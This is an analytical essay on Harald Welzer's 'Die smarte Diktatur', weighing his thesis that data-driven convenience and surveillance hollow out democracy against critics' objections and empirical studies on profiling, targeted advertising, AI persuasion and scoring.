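# Harald Welzer's "Die smarte Diktatur": how digital convenience could end freedom without force

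## The book and its claim that a dictatorship can grow inside a democracy

Harald Welzer's *Die smarte Diktatur* ("The Smart Dictatorship") is a work of social criticism published in 2016 by S. Fischer in Frankfurt. Welzer, a German sociologist and social psychologist, argues that a new type of dictatorship is growing inside Western democracies while their constitutions, parliaments and courts stay in place. He calls it a "smart dictatorship", by which he means rule over people through data, consumption and convenience. It needs no coup and no informers, because citizens supply the necessary data themselves, mostly for convenience.

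### Welzer's background and the plan of the book

Welzer, born in 1958, worked for years on the Nazi period. *Täter* (2005) is about how ordinary people become mass murderers, and *Soldaten* (2011), written with Sönke Neitzel, draws on wartime transcripts of German prisoners of war talking about fighting and killing. He also wrote about climate change and sustainability. *Klimakriege* (2008) is about what people will kill for in the twenty-first century, and *Selbst denken* (2013) is presented as a guide to resistance. His last book before *Die smarte Diktatur*, written with Michael Pauen, defends autonomy, the ability to judge and decide for oneself. By 2016 he was running Futurzwei, a foundation that publishes stories of people who live and do business more sustainably, and he held a chair in transformation design at Flensburg. According to the author's note in his *Deutschland als Zukunft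 von gestern*, he also sat on the German government's council for sustainable development.

Welzer's research on the Nazi period led to the book, as he explained in LfDI Baden-Württemberg's *Vom Follower zum mündigen Bürger* (2021), a public conversation held that September with the German state's data protection office. He had been studying how people persecuted by the Nazis survived, and had met some whom helpers had hidden or smuggled out of the country. He then had the terrible thought that none of them would survive today, because others would know everything about them long before anything looked dangerous. He thought the secrecy and conspiracy that their survival had depended on no longer existed.

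This explains why Welzer draws a comparison with totalitarianism, meaning rule that seeks to control every part of life, including private life. Privacy here means a sphere of life and thought that the state, companies and other people cannot enter without consent. The thought about the survivors concerns what would happen if a persecuting government came back, but the book also makes the stronger claim that a dictatorship can grow inside a democracy.

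The book has eight chapters. The first is on surveillance, and the next three are on ecology, capitalism and freedom. In the titles of the latter two, Welzer asks whether capitalism is still capitalism and freedom still freedom. Chapter 5 is on consumption and the "reduced" personality. Chapter 6 is mockingly titled "Welcome to the Knetozän", a word modelled on the names of geological epochs. The last two chapters are on the future and resistance.

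Welzer deliberately covers climate change, inequality, refugees, digitalisation and surveillance together. He complains that people have got used to treating them as separate when they are connected. In his account, emissions rise because of consumption and hyperconsumption (Hyperkonsum), his term for ever-growing buying that exceeds need and damages the environment. Global competition makes firms extract materials and energy as cheaply as possible, at the expense of nature and workers. That produces inequality, then conflict, war and terrorism, and states and companies respond with surveillance. The same surveillance apparatus then influences each person individually to consume even more, and the cycle starts again.

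All the links refer to something real, but Welzer lists them in a single long sentence without indicating how strong each one is. It is much easier to show that terrorism led to more surveillance than that cheap raw materials led to terrorism. Brigitte Ecker, in her review *Harald Welzer* (2017) for the journal of the Austrian librarians' association, found that he strays much too far from his subject when he discusses the environment and the Third World, repeats himself and becomes tendentious.

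### How a democracy is supposed to dissolve

Welzer begins his argument about freedom with a car accident from his last year at school, when he was part of a left-wing, anti-nuclear crowd. He backed an orange Beetle out of a parking space without looking, and a taxi ran into it. The accident was entirely his fault. The taxi's passenger, a man in a suit and tie, got out and shouted that these anarchists belonged behind bars. A policeman told the man to get back into the taxi and stop insulting respectable citizens, or they would report him, and they would have very good witnesses. Until then, Welzer had regarded the police as the other side.

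He learned from it that freedom has to be secured. A modern state rests on the idea of freedom, but it needs an administration, courts and police to secure that freedom in practice, including for people who dislike the state. So Welzer is no libertarian, and a strong state as such doesn't worry him. He worries about what happens when the institutions that protect people weaken, or when nobody notices that those institutions need defending.

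Welzer describes new opponents of the free society who are hard to notice because they come from inside it. Everyone recognises Nazis, skinheads and the killers of the Islamic State as hostile, but these people listen to the same music and go to the same clubs as everyone else. They say in a very friendly way that they want to improve the world, and they never check whether anyone has asked them to. He compares them to party guests who everyone assumes were invited by somebody else.

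It's a good image, but it would also fit many harmless people, since charities and churches try to improve the world unasked too. To tell an enemy of freedom from an ordinary reformer or salesman, you have to know what power the person has. Welzer argues that this power comes from capital and data, which both accumulate with those who are already strong.

In the next step, which Welzer calls a voluntary capitulation, people give up their freedom to these friendly opponents without being forced. He calls the habit self-incapacitation (Selbstentmündigung), after the old German legal term for declaring a person unfit to manage their own affairs. His own account leaves it unclear how voluntary this is. He suggests that the new opponents may already have shaped the public's views so far that people merely believe those views are their own. If so, the capitulation is at least partly the product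 of influence, and that part is not voluntary. Ecker raises a more practical difficulty. No law obliges anyone in Austria to own a computer or a mobile phone, but in practice more and more things require one, and customers who want to deal with a bank the conventional way may have to pay high fees.

As citizens give way, Welzer sees power shifting from national governments and democratic institutions to the owners of capital and data, in what he describes as a neo-feudalism. Unlike historical feudalism, it has no religious foundation. But he writes that people must still believe in a higher power that brings good and bad luck, which is now the market, and that the weak are seen as simply unlucky.

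The Munich computer scientist Wolfgang Hesse (2020) adopts most of this account in *Das Zerstörungspotenzial von Big Data und Künstlicher Intelligenz für die Demokratie*. He describes neo-feudalism as a creeping process that has been under way for almost a generation and is hollowing out associations and trade unions as well as the state. He also quotes the sentence on page 200 of Welzer's book that states its thesis: "the dissolution of democracy takes place within the framework of democracy." The constitution stays in force and people use the freedoms it guarantees, but the purpose of those freedoms disappears.

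Hesse takes an example from the book: Peter Thiel, the investor who co-founded PayPal and made a great deal of money from Facebook. Thiel has written that he no longer believes democracy and freedom go together, and has put his hopes in a single person who might create or spread the machinery of freedom that capitalism needs. His views are good evidence that some people with capital and data would not miss democracy, but to show that democracy is dissolving, one would need to know what Thiel and those who think like him have been able to do against the will of an elected majority.

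### The old totalitarianism and the new

In an undated interview, Welzer set out the differences from earlier dictatorships. The interviewer mentions a proposal by the writer Hans Magnus Enzensberger to switch off one's mobile phone. In *Defend Yourselves!*, published in February 2014, Enzensberger (2014) actually told readers of the *Frankfurter Allgemeine Zeitung* to throw it away. The interview is therefore probably later than that, and it appears to predate the book.

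Historically, totalitarian rule has followed a revolution or a change of regime. Welzer says the digital kind needs neither. It spreads while coexisting peacefully with the existing state, and the system gradually abolishes itself. For a long time he thought things were not so bad as long as the rule of law held, and that the danger would become concrete only if the regime changed. Then he began to wonder whether changes in social relations might transform the system while the regime stayed in place. He poses this as a question in the interview, and it is the book's central question.

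Welzer's contrast with earlier dictatorships is less clear-cut than he suggests. Hitler was lawfully appointed chancellor in January 1933, and parliament then voted to let him make laws without it, so a democracy can end partly through its own procedures. But the Nazis also arrested deputies and banned the other parties within months, and they did so openly. Welzer describes a process without such visible events, which makes it harder to resist and also harder to prove.

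The two cases differ most in their use of violence. The old movements had uniforms, marches and massive force, and many people died for resisting. Today a person could resist simply by not using digital services, but Welzer says most people find the idea unthinkable, even ridiculous. One could argue that the low risk of refusing is the best reason not to speak of totalitarianism. Some historians describe Nazi Germany and East Germany as consensus dictatorships, which ruled mainly through popular support, so a lack of terror in most people's lives does not rule out totalitarianism. But both states kept prisons for those who stepped outside the consensus, and the digital case has no equivalent.

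Secret police had to collect information laboriously, by force if necessary, whereas users now provide their data and companies need only harvest it. Welzer adds that the harm continues because legislators and governments do not stop the harvesting. This fits poorly with the rest of his argument, because if they could stop it but don't, the decisive power still lies with bodies that voters can replace.

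Welzer is most scornful of what the new order offers. The Russian revolutionaries proclaimed a new man, and he grants that this at least offered the prospect of a free person released from servitude. Silicon Valley promises that everything will become a little more comfortable, and that people who monitor their pulse and count their steps will function better within a system whose framework is already fixed. The comparison fits the Bolsheviks better than the Nazis, who promised membership of a master race and rejected the idea of the free individual.

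The interviewer suggests that a concrete opponent may be difficult to name. Welzer disagrees and names Google, Amazon and Uber, which in his view do not even hide their intentions. But these companies do not rule as a government would, since they pursue different businesses, none can imprison anybody, and none gives orders to the others. On whether companies or the state now pose the greater threat to privacy, Welzer said in a conversation with LfDI Baden-Württemberg that one could not really answer the question, since both intrude, in different ways and with different interests.

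### Is "dictatorship" the right word?

A simple objection is that the countries Welzer writes about are not dictatorships in the ordinary sense of the word. Their elections, courts and opposition parties still work, and there is no single ruler. Less than two weeks after his conversation in Stuttgart, German voters ended sixteen years of Christian Democratic chancellorship. The conversation itself is a small piece of counter-evidence, because a state office whose job is to limit surveillance, including by the state, invited Welzer to its premises to explain what was wrong.

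Welzer could reply that his theory predicts this, since the new dictatorship leaves the institutions standing. The reply is partly fair, but it means that working elections are evidence neither for nor against the thesis. Some other sign then has to show that power has moved, or the thesis would be true of every democracy at all times. That sign could be a law that companies repeatedly break without consequence, or evidence that someone else can reliably determine how voters decide.

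Ecker's review argues that smart dictatorships existed inside democracies before information technology, and that such means of pressure do not depend on any particular technology. The review gives no example of an older one, which weakens the point. Ecker concedes that bullies once had to appear in person, that intelligence services and companies once needed large staffs and budgets to find out what they now learn with little effort, and that the gaps people could still use under Hitler and Stalin have become harder to find. Ecker nonetheless calls the book disappointing on the whole, finds that its condemnation of the digital world follows the pattern "analogue is good, digital is bad", and remarks that one can buy it on Amazon. That remark is a bit petty as a charge of hypocrisy, but it works better as an observation about dictatorship, because dictatorships do not usually sell books that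 denounce them.

Directly after announcing the smart dictatorship, Welzer gives an example that involves no dictator. Justine Sacco, a communications director at the American company IAC, posted a tasteless joke about Africa, AIDS and being white before boarding a flight from London to Cape Town. When she landed after eleven hours without a connection, she was the most discussed person on Twitter worldwide, and strangers had come to the airport to photograph her. She later lost her job. Welzer describes this as a trial that others opened and decided in her absence, with the verdict online and the punishment in real life. The treatment was cruel, but it came from a crowd and then an employer, and no one ordered it. Grouping her case with intelligence services and advertising companies stretches the term "smart dictatorship" to cover nearly any power that some people have over others by digital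 means.

Calling all this a "dictatorship" also makes it easy for readers to assume a single will behind it. Welzer said in the interview that the new totalitarianism comes about almost automatically. Werner Meixner, in *Total vernetzt*, a lecture that borrows the phrase "smart dictatorship" and quotes the book, speaks instead of an attack on the constitutional foundations of the German state whose "main goal" is to dissolve citizens' private sphere. An attack with a goal implies someone pursuing it, so Meixner turns a process that no one steers into something very like a plan.

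Still, the word "dictatorship" has some uses that a milder one would not. It breaks the habit of thinking that freedom is safe as long as nobody in uniform has taken over the broadcasting stations. It also encourages people to judge a technology by what a hostile government could do with it, and Welzer's knowledge of the Nazi period gives him some authority on that point. But this supports only the more modest of his two claims, that nobody could hide from a future persecutor who inherited today's data. That conditional warning can be true even in a perfectly healthy democracy. His stronger claim, that democracy is already dissolving with no persecutor in sight, needs evidence other than the fate of people in hiding in 1943.

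By 2021 Welzer had moved some way towards the weaker claim. He told LfDI Baden-Württemberg that he would perhaps no longer put things so dramatically, and that he was far from saying "we now live in a totalitarian society". He admitted that the book lacked nuance in places and said its purpose had been to show what was possible. He also praised democratic institutions for their slowness, which delays sudden impulses and populist moods until somebody has dealt with them properly, and pointed to seventy successful years in West Germany. These remarks are hard to reconcile with the idea that democracy is dissolving.

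Welzer kept the thesis but recast it as a question, asking whether a form of state can be hollowed out from within during a transformation as deep as the digital one that nobody is steering. He said that a great deal had already shifted to the disadvantage of democracy and of citizens' control over what others know about them, and that it might be a mistake to believe all is well as long as the regime does not change. Supporting this version of the claim no longer involves identifying a dictator or a date on which freedom ends, but someone would still have to show which powers citizens have lost and who has gained them.

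## From personal data to control over people

Welzer's claim that power has shifted depends on a mechanism that turns everyday behaviour into influence. People leave data whenever they use a digital service. Companies collect and combine the data and use software to predict what each person will do. The companies, or others who pay them, then adjust what people see, the prices they are offered and sometimes what they are allowed to do. People's reactions supply new data. Welzer describes much of this process in *Digitalisation as the Colonialisation of Our Living Environment* (2019). Every action prompts a request for a rating, and every search, movement and message adds to a profile of the user. The profile predicts behaviour, and the predictions generate needs, ideally along with the wish to satisfy them at once.

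Behavioural steering means using data in this way to predict and influence what a person does. Scoring turns the data into a number that others use to decide how to treat the person.

### An invented example: the sleepless customer

Suppose a woman in Hanover starts waking at three in the morning. She searches for herbal teas, her watch records the short nights, and she orders earplugs. An advertising company links these records through her email address and puts her in a group of people who sleep badly. Its software estimates that members of this group are four times as likely as other people to buy a mattress within a month. A mattress maker pays to show her an advertisement at three in the morning. She clicks on it, and the advertising company counts the click as further evidence that she sleeps badly. An online shop withholds its usual discount because people who shop at that hour seldom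 compare prices. An insurer with access to the same data uses it to calculate a health score and offers her a more expensive policy.

In fact she has a new baby. The mattress maker has wasted a few cents advertising to her, while she may pay the higher premium for years. She could have ignored the advertisement, but she has to pay the premium if she wants the insurance.

### Google's discovery and the intelligence services

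In the account Welzer gave LfDI Baden-Württemberg of how this business began, Google at first offered a harmless search algorithm and hoped to sell advertising space next to it, as a magazine does. At a precarious moment for the company, somebody there had the idea, which Welzer calls both brilliant and terrible, that people using the search engine were supplying far more than Google could offer in return. From then on, people gave their personal data in exchange for "free" services. Strictly speaking, Google mostly sells advertisers access to people and keeps the data to itself, so it has more control than the advertiser over who sees what.

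Welzer writes that the BND, Germany's foreign intelligence service, then wanted to profit too. He thinks security agencies always tend to overstep their limits, because they can never know enough about people. The documents Edward Snowden leaked in 2013 support this view, at least for the United States, where the National Security Agency was obtaining data from Google, Facebook and other companies.

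His German example fits less well. He was outraged that German authorities had ordered Pegasus, phone spyware that had just caused a scandal because its users had targeted politicians. But an agency that can break into a phone does not need Google's help. Nor do investigators need it to install spyware on private computers and phones, which the Bundestag allowed in the 2017 law that Meixner attacks. States would have had strong means of surveillance even if Google had kept selling advertisements the way a magazine does.

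### Why privacy stands in the way of total rule

In a passage of the book that Meixner quotes, Welzer calls privacy the central obstacle to total rule. As long as people have a space that no one else can enter, least of all the state, nobody can control them completely. He gave LfDI Baden-Württemberg a more political reason why privacy matters. Citizens can seriously argue in public, organise parties and represent their interests only if they have been able to think and form alliances unobserved. Even a business cannot compete if all its ideas become public immediately. The secret ballot works on the same principle, because employers and officials cannot punish people for votes they cannot see.

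Welzer went on to say that once we have no privacy left, we live in a totalitarian system. That goes too far, even on his own argument that privacy is an obstacle to total rule. Once privacy is gone, someone must still want total rule and have the means to enforce it.

His best evidence comes from people who escaped a state that had both the will and the means. Cioma Schönhaus, to whose memory he dedicated the book, was nineteen when he went into hiding in Berlin in 1942, after the Nazis had deported his parents, whom they murdered. According to *Cioma Schönhaus né Samson Schönhaus*, a short biography from the Gedenkstätte Stille Helden (Berlin's memorial to people in hiding and their helpers), he set up a forgery workshop with the printer Ludwig Lichtwitz and made more than 200 identity papers for a Protestant aid network. When he lost his own forged papers, the authorities put him on a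 nationwide wanted list, and Helene Jacobs, a member of the network, hid him in her home. A denunciation exposed the network in August 1943. That October he cycled to southern Germany and slipped across the Swiss border.

Much of this depended on officials being unable to check things quickly. A policeman could examine a forged paper, but he could not compare the face in front of him with a database.

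In *Submerged on the Surface*, the historian Lutjens estimates that about 6,500 Berlin Jews went into hiding and some 1,700 of them survived. They usually moved around the city and dealt with non-Jews, mainly concealing that they were Jewish, rather than staying out of sight as Anne Frank did. Charlotte Bamberg, who vanished in February 1943 to avoid deportation, used to walk a countess's five Scottish terriers to the bus stop. One day a terrier went for the cat she was also leading, and people opened their windows all along the street. Such cases help Welzer more than stories of attics would, because someone who lives among strangers under a false name needs the name to withstand a check, while a person behind a false wall leaves few traces with or without computers.

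Still, "nobody" is too strong a word. Even when the files were on paper, roughly three quarters of those who went into hiding in Berlin did not survive in hiding there. And some people have managed to hide in the digital age. Daniela Klette, whom police wanted as a member of the Red Army Faction, a left-wing terrorist group, lived underground for about thirty years, much of that time in Berlin under a false name. Shortly before police arrested her in February 2024, a journalist using a commercial face-search program came close to finding her when he turned up pictures of her with a capoeira group.

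Ecker disputes the claim that data always stay on the net. Researchers often find that data have disappeared, and old formats can't be read without an old device. She is right, but this would be little help to persecuted people, who can't choose which records disappear. One surviving membership list of a congregation could be enough to identify them. Ecker adds that material spreads in real time, and that deleting all of it is difficult even when the people responsible cooperate.

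### The prison tower and the crowd

Hesse reports that Welzer, on page 53, describes data collection as a new form of panopticon, the prison that the English philosopher Jeremy Bentham designed in the late eighteenth century. A guard at a central point can see into every cell, but the prisoners cannot tell whether he is looking, so they behave as if he always were. Hesse extends the comparison to smart houses, toys and body sensors, whose data seem worthless until somebody analyses them.

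The comparison has a weakness. Bentham's prison controls its inmates only because they know about the tower, since people who have no idea they are being watched have no reason to behave differently. Targeted advertising works without people knowing about it, and Hesse himself remarks that those who receive it do not even suspect where it comes from.

The panopticon fits better where people feel watched. Welzer told LfDI Baden-Württemberg about interviews he and colleagues had conducted on working from home during the pandemic. The interviewees hardly mentioned surveillance, except to say they felt they were working more because somebody could observe their work. He also described a presenter whose Apple Watch showed him every morning how well he had slept, and whether he had slept better than 94 per cent of other people. The wearer of such a watch is both guard and prisoner, but can take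 it off. Welzer cites Andreas Bernard's argument that this kind of self-tracking grew out of methods psychologists and criminologists used to monitor deviant behaviour.

The people watching Justine Sacco were other users. She was a communications director whose joke about AIDS spread worldwide while she was on a plane. Welzer describes how users kept one another informed with the hashtag #HasJustineLandedYet. Her employer publicly condemned the joke while she was still in the air. People then dug up and published her old tweets. Some users went to the airport, and for Welzer this was the moment when a virtual readiness for violence became real.

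Nobody in Sacco's case needed a profile of her or a prediction about her. Anyone who followed the case had reason to be careful about what they posted, so the crowd affected people somewhat as Bentham's tower would. But a guard can decide what he wants prisoners to do, and no one could have directed this crowd that precisely.

### How well data predict and how far they persuade

Prediction is the part of the chain with the best evidence. *Online reading habits can reveal personality traits* (2023) cites the finding that an algorithm with 300 of a user's Facebook "likes" can infer personality more accurately than the user's spouse. The finding comes from a 2015 study by Wu Youyou, Michal Kosinski and David Stillwell, who defined accuracy as agreement with the user's answers to a questionnaire. The average correlation was about 0.56, so the likes accounted for roughly a third of the differences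 between people, which is substantial but leaves most of the differences unexplained. Hesse, who uses Kosinski's method as a leading example, concedes that people dispute whether it decided the 2016 American election.

Meixner objects that probabilities apply only to groups, not to individuals. He describes the profile as a digital double that resembles the real person only as much as the business requires. Welzer comes close to this view in his 2019 essay, where he argues that people interpret everything they encounter, so something unpredictable always lies between cause and effect. Oddly, the same essay also presents profiles as predictors of behaviour. The two ideas are compatible if the predictions concern groups, and such predictions are enough for a seller. If three people in a hundred buy instead of one, a campaign may pay for itself even though 97 people bought nothing.

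Persuasion is harder to demonstrate. In the best-known early test, from 2017, Sandra Matz, Kosinski and colleagues used Facebook likes to identify outgoing and reserved women, and showed them beauty advertisements written for one type or the other. Women who saw an advertisement matching their type were about 50 per cent more likely to buy. But the campaign reached about 3.1 million users and led to about 390 purchases, or roughly one for every 8,000 people.

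Even the 50 per cent is uncertain. The platform's software decides which people within an audience see an advertisement, so the people who see one advertisement may already differ from those who see another. Dean Eckles and colleagues made this objection to Matz's study in 2018. The American Marketing Association's *Can You Trust Your Ad Data?* (2025) uses simulations and a real campaign to demonstrate the same problem in the tests that platforms offer to advertisers.

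Other common measurements exaggerate too. In *A Comparison of Approaches to Advertising Measurement*, Gordon, Zettelmeyer and Bhargava (2023) tested methods that don't use random assignment against 15 randomised advertising experiments at Facebook in the United States. These methods overestimated the advertisements' effect. In half of the studies, the estimated increase in purchases was off by a factor of three. Bhargava works for Meta, Facebook's owner, which has no obvious interest in such a result. Critics who accept the industry's figures will therefore overestimate how much advertising steers people.

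Later experiments still find some effect. *The potential of generative AI for personalized persuasion at scale* (2024) tested iPhone advertisements that AI had written for different personalities. Participants judged the advertisements and said how much they would pay for the phone. When the advertisement was written for extraverts, they offered about $33 more for each standard deviation of extraversion, which is roughly the distance between an average person and someone more outgoing than five people in six. For openness to new experience the figure was $19, but the data were also compatible with no effect. Participants only said they would pay these amounts, which is easier than paying them.

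*Warning people that they are being microtargeted fails to eliminate persuasive advantage* (2025) reports experiments with political advertisements that did or did not match a participant's openness. Participants still found the matching advertisements more persuasive when they had been told about the targeting. This supports Welzer's argument, because it suggests that knowing about the manipulation is not enough to protect people from it. However, people who find an advertisement persuasive do not necessarily change their vote.

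A conversation can influence people more than a fixed advertisement can. In *On the Conversational Persuasiveness of GPT-4* (2025), Francesco Salvi and colleagues had 900 people debate online with a human or with GPT-4, an OpenAI model. When GPT-4 had basic facts about its opponent, such as age, education and political affiliation, the odds that the opponent moved towards its position were 81 per cent higher than with a human debater. Without those facts, GPT-4 was about as persuasive as a human.

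*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), a much larger study by Kobi Hackenburg and colleagues, found that personal data helped far less. Nearly 77,000 people in Britain discussed political issues with 19 models. Personalisation increased persuasion by less than one percentage point on average, while special training made models up to 51 per cent more persuasive. Both studies used models that are now well behind the best, so they probably understate how persuasive a current model could be.

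If the larger study is right, the power to persuade lies mainly with whoever trains and runs the model, and a company could influence people it knows almost nothing about. This would support Welzer's fear of concentrated power but weaken his explanation of where that power comes from.

### When a score decides

A bank, landlord or employer already has power over people and can use personal data to exercise it without persuading anyone. Stefan Brink, the data protection commissioner who interviewed Welzer for LfDI Baden-Württemberg, described employers who had analysed communications among their staff. They identified the people at the centre and the outsiders whose emails colleagues read late or deleted unread, and used this to choose whom to dismiss. Brink called the analysis technically brilliant and grossly illegal.

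Ecker, who is otherwise critical of the book, agrees with Welzer here. She writes that combining scattered information, as in scoring, often leads to false conclusions, and that the information is often false too. Meixner adds that the errors harm the person being scored, who cannot inspect the method or correct the result. So scoring can be dangerous even when it predicts badly. An employee on the margins of the email traffic would lose the job even if they got the most work done.

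Welzer's most extreme example is China. In his 2019 essay he predicted that by 2020 the country would have created a system of perfect behavioural monitoring that rewarded desired behaviour with discounts and perks and punished deviance. He told LfDI Baden-Württemberg in 2021 that Stalin and Hitler would have greatly envied the social credit system. Hesse wrote in 2020 that China was introducing a nationwide points system that would make access to social benefits depend on a citizen's score.

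The forecast was wrong. A government plan from 2014 was due to end in 2020, but China had no national score for every citizen by then. Vincent Brussee of MERICS, a Berlin institute for research on China, described the system in *China's Social Credit Score* (2022) as much more fragmented, made up largely of blacklists and records of whether companies and people obey existing rules. Some towns, such as Rongcheng, experimented with points for residents. In December 2020 the central government issued guidance that punishments needed a basis in law. Some punishments are nonetheless severe. People whom courts have listed for failing to comply with judgments cannot buy plane or high-speed rail tickets.

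Xinjiang, the region in western China where the authorities detained huge numbers of Uyghurs and other Muslims, came closer to Welzer's forecast. Human Rights Watch reported in 2019 that police there used a central platform that combined personal data from many sources and flagged people for investigation, and that the authorities sent some of those people to camps. But police collected much of the data at checkpoints and on home visits, and did not need to win people over with convenience.

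## Why people accept it: convenience, consumption and the burden of choice

Most people in Germany and the United States hand over their data without being forced to. Welzer argues that they do so because freedom is hard work and they are glad to give some of it up.

### Freedom as a burden

In the undated interview on digital totalitarianism, Welzer said that a free person has to make decisions, plan, get organised and work out what sort of person to be. Intellectuals tend to enjoy this, he said, but for many other people it is also an imposition. He thinks this is why totalitarian systems have found so much willing support in modern times.

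Welzer takes the idea from Erich Fromm and Hannah Arendt, German-Jewish émigrés to the United States. Fromm, a psychoanalyst, argued in *Escape from Freedom* (1941) that modern people had left behind the fixed ranks and duties of the Middle Ages but become isolated and anxious. He thought some then submit to a leader, while others conform so thoroughly that they mistake other people's wishes for their own. Welzer told LfDI Baden-Württemberg that Arendt showed that freedom is a burden because people have to take responsibility for what they do. In the first chapter of *Die smarte Diktatur*, he calls the fear of freedom and of being left alone the most dangerous motives for fighting modern society.

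Fromm's conformists resemble Welzer's phone users, but Fromm wanted to explain why frightened people had supported Hitler. Someone who leaves the heating to a thermostat is not usually frightened and escapes little responsibility. For Fromm's theory to apply, giving up small decisions would have to make people more willing to give up large ones, such as what to believe and whom to obey.

Welzer gave the everyday example of someone who gets into a self-driving car, lets the house regulate its own temperature and has a smartphone order sausage before he is hungry. Welzer said that such a person wants total tutelage, and that he could no longer explain this psychologically. He did not understand how anyone could wish to be stupid and incapable of deciding. This admission means that his theory fails to explain the cases he chose to illustrate it.

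By 2021 he had a less dramatic explanation. He told LfDI Baden-Württemberg that people are busy with their jobs, families and everyday problems, and that academics wrongly imagine everyone is constantly looking for important information and then acting on it. He thinks knowledge and action are loosely connected at best. People already download apps they know are bad for their privacy, so he thinks telling them more about their data would change little.

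### Does delegation weaken judgement?

The word "self-incapacitation" implies that people lose the ability to judge, not just that they use it less. Yet Welzer also said in 2021 that nobody is fully autonomous. Citizens live within infrastructures, traditions and laws, and they rightly give up some autonomy, for example by leaving the use of force to the police. Delegation can therefore make people freer, but Welzer gives no rule for telling helpful delegation from harmful. A reasonable rule would be that delegation is harmful when people can no longer do the task themselves, take it back or find out what is being done in their name.

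Some evidence suggests that people can lose a skill by delegating it. Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied doctors at four Polish centres who had begun using AI to help find growths in the bowel. In examinations without AI, the doctors found growths in 28 per cent of patients before the centres introduced it and in 22 per cent afterwards. Other changes at the centres may have contributed to the drop. Spotting a growth is also a much narrower ability than judging how to live, which Welzer fears people will lose.

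People who measure themselves still make their own decisions, but they may do so by somebody else's standard. In his 2019 essay on digitalisation as colonisation, Welzer argues that domination is close to perfect when people no longer experience it as alien and believe they follow its norms voluntarily, for their own good. They first have to believe that they are deficient, just as colonial rulers persuaded their subjects that they were childish and uncivilised. Then they start measuring how deficient they are. Members of the "quantified self" movement record as much of their lives as possible to "optimise human existence", as one of its gurus put it. The comparison leaves out the military force used in colonial rule, but the psychological point doesn't depend on it.

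The daily target of 10,000 steps, for example, goes back to a pedometer that a Japanese company began selling in 1965 under a name meaning "10,000-step meter". People around the world now feel lazy after 8,000. I-Min Lee and colleagues (2019) found that older American women who walked more were less likely to die during the study, but only up to about 7,500 steps a day. So the target was fairly arbitrary, but the advice to walk more was probably sound. People can have good reasons for adopting a norm that came from outside. Welzer would need to show that they can no longer question it, and anyone who has chosen to stop using a step counter has done so.

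### Problems without a correct answer

Welzer also argues that software cannot solve the problems of living together. He borrows a distinction from Heinz von Foerster, an Austrian-American physicist and pioneer of cybernetics, the study of control and feedback. Von Foerster called a machine trivial if, like a doorbell, it always produces the same output *y* from the same input *x*, so that *y = f(x)*. A non-trivial machine also has an internal state *z*. Its output is *y = f(x, z)*, and each input also changes the state to *z′ = g(x, z)*. If you press the same button twice, you may get two different results, and somebody who sees only the buttons and the results may never work out the rule. People are also non-trivial in this sense. For example, they laugh less the second time they hear a joke.

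Welzer applies the distinction to problems. A self-regulating house can keep a room at 20 degrees with a simple if-then rule. But suppose two people share the house, one always cold and the other short of money. What they owe each other depends on how each interprets the other's behaviour, and an arrangement that suited both in November may cause a row in January if one of them has lost a job.

This doesn't work as a claim about computers. A computer has a memory, so it is a non-trivial machine in von Foerster's sense. Programmers of current AI also do not write an if-then rule for every case. An AI model might well suggest a compromise that both housemates prefer to their own ideas.

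Responsibility is a better reason to worry about delegation than the temperature of a room. Von Foerster held that people can only really decide questions that are undecidable in principle, because some set of rules has already settled all the others. People are free to choose how they answer these undecidable questions, and they are responsible for what they choose. If the housemates take the AI's advice, they have still made a choice, and the one who is cold can blame the other but not the software. This responsibility is the burden Fromm and Arendt had in mind.

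### Who does the incapacitating?

The term "self-incapacitation" blames users. In *Digitale Entmündigung und User Experience Design* (2018), the philosopher Rainer Mühlhoff writes of "incapacitation" (*Entmündigung*) instead. Kant wrote that people are to blame for their own immaturity if they have a mind but lack the courage to use it without guidance. Mühlhoff examines how others deprive people of the use of their minds, and he finds much of the answer in the design of screens.

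In 2012 Facebook changed the window in which users gave an outside app, such as a game, access to their profiles. The old window had two equal buttons, one to allow access and one to refuse it. The new window had a single button labelled "Play Game" and no longer included the word "permission". Facebook put the details below the button, where most people do not look, and users had to click further to see which data the app would receive. A click on the button showed that a user wanted to play, but not whether they also wanted to give a stranger their email address.

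Such designs can arise without anyone setting out to deceive. Companies randomly show each visitor one of two versions of a page and keep the version that gets more of the clicks they want. If they do this often enough, they will end up with a page that is very good at obtaining consent, even if nobody knows why it works. Mühlhoff says that no single person planned the overall result, although some companies profit from users' ignorance and deliberately encourage it.

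Mühlhoff does not measure how much consent depends on layout, but Midas Nouwens and colleagues measured this for cookie notices in *Dark Patterns after the GDPR* (2020). When they removed the opt-out button from the first page, consent rose by 22 to 23 percentage points. Only 40 people took part, so the exact figure is uncertain. If it is roughly right, most answers did not depend on the button, but a substantial minority of people consented because of where it was, and it would be odd to call this a voluntary capitulation.

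Mühlhoff also worries that manufacturers hide how devices work. The switch on a vacuum cleaner's nozzle used to show whether the bristles were out, but newer switches show a picture of tiles or carpet. Some microwaves have controls for power and time. Others have buttons for fish, chicken and popcorn, and their owners may never learn that these buttons only set power and time. Users choose what they want done and no longer need to understand how the device does it. Mühlhoff admits that many people could not use technology at all without simple controls. He objects only when designers keep people from understanding or influencing what a device does.

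How people behave at work is evidence against Welzer's view. Stefan Brink, the data protection commissioner, told Welzer at LfDI Baden-Württemberg that he never hears employees say they have nothing to hide. If they suspect the boss is reading their emails, they complain and send his office the evidence. Welzer's explanation was that employees know who has power over them, whereas users of a platform wonder what Google could possibly do to them. If so, people have not lost their judgement, and they use it when they can see who might harm them.

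### What people get out of it

In *Überwachen und konsumieren* (2021), the social anthropologist Nils Zurawski argues that critics of surveillance have paid too little attention to what people like about it. In his research on loyalty cards, shoppers knew companies were collecting data about them, but other aspects of shopping mattered more. He suggests that people adopt digital services because they want to be modern, to distinguish themselves from others and to have servants.

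The wish for servants explains the cases that baffled Welzer. A self-driving car is a chauffeur for people who cannot afford to hire one. As Zurawski points out, rail passengers can already read in comfort at more than 200 kilometres an hour, so relief from steering cannot be the car's whole attraction. The owner of a smart home can show visitors that he has things done for him. On this view, the man whose phone orders his sausage feels like the master of a household rather than feeling stupid.

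Status is a less convincing motive for things that people use in private. Zurawski wonders why 25 million women used an app to track their periods when tracking had mostly worked well enough without one and Facebook was able to obtain data from the app. The obvious reason is that they found it useful. Ecker's review, *Harald Welzer*, gives further examples. Online groups help people who can't get to the meetings of a self-help group, or whose fellow members live all over Austria or abroad, and students with jobs would miss a great deal of information without digital services. Digital services let these people do more than they could before, rather than incapacitating them.

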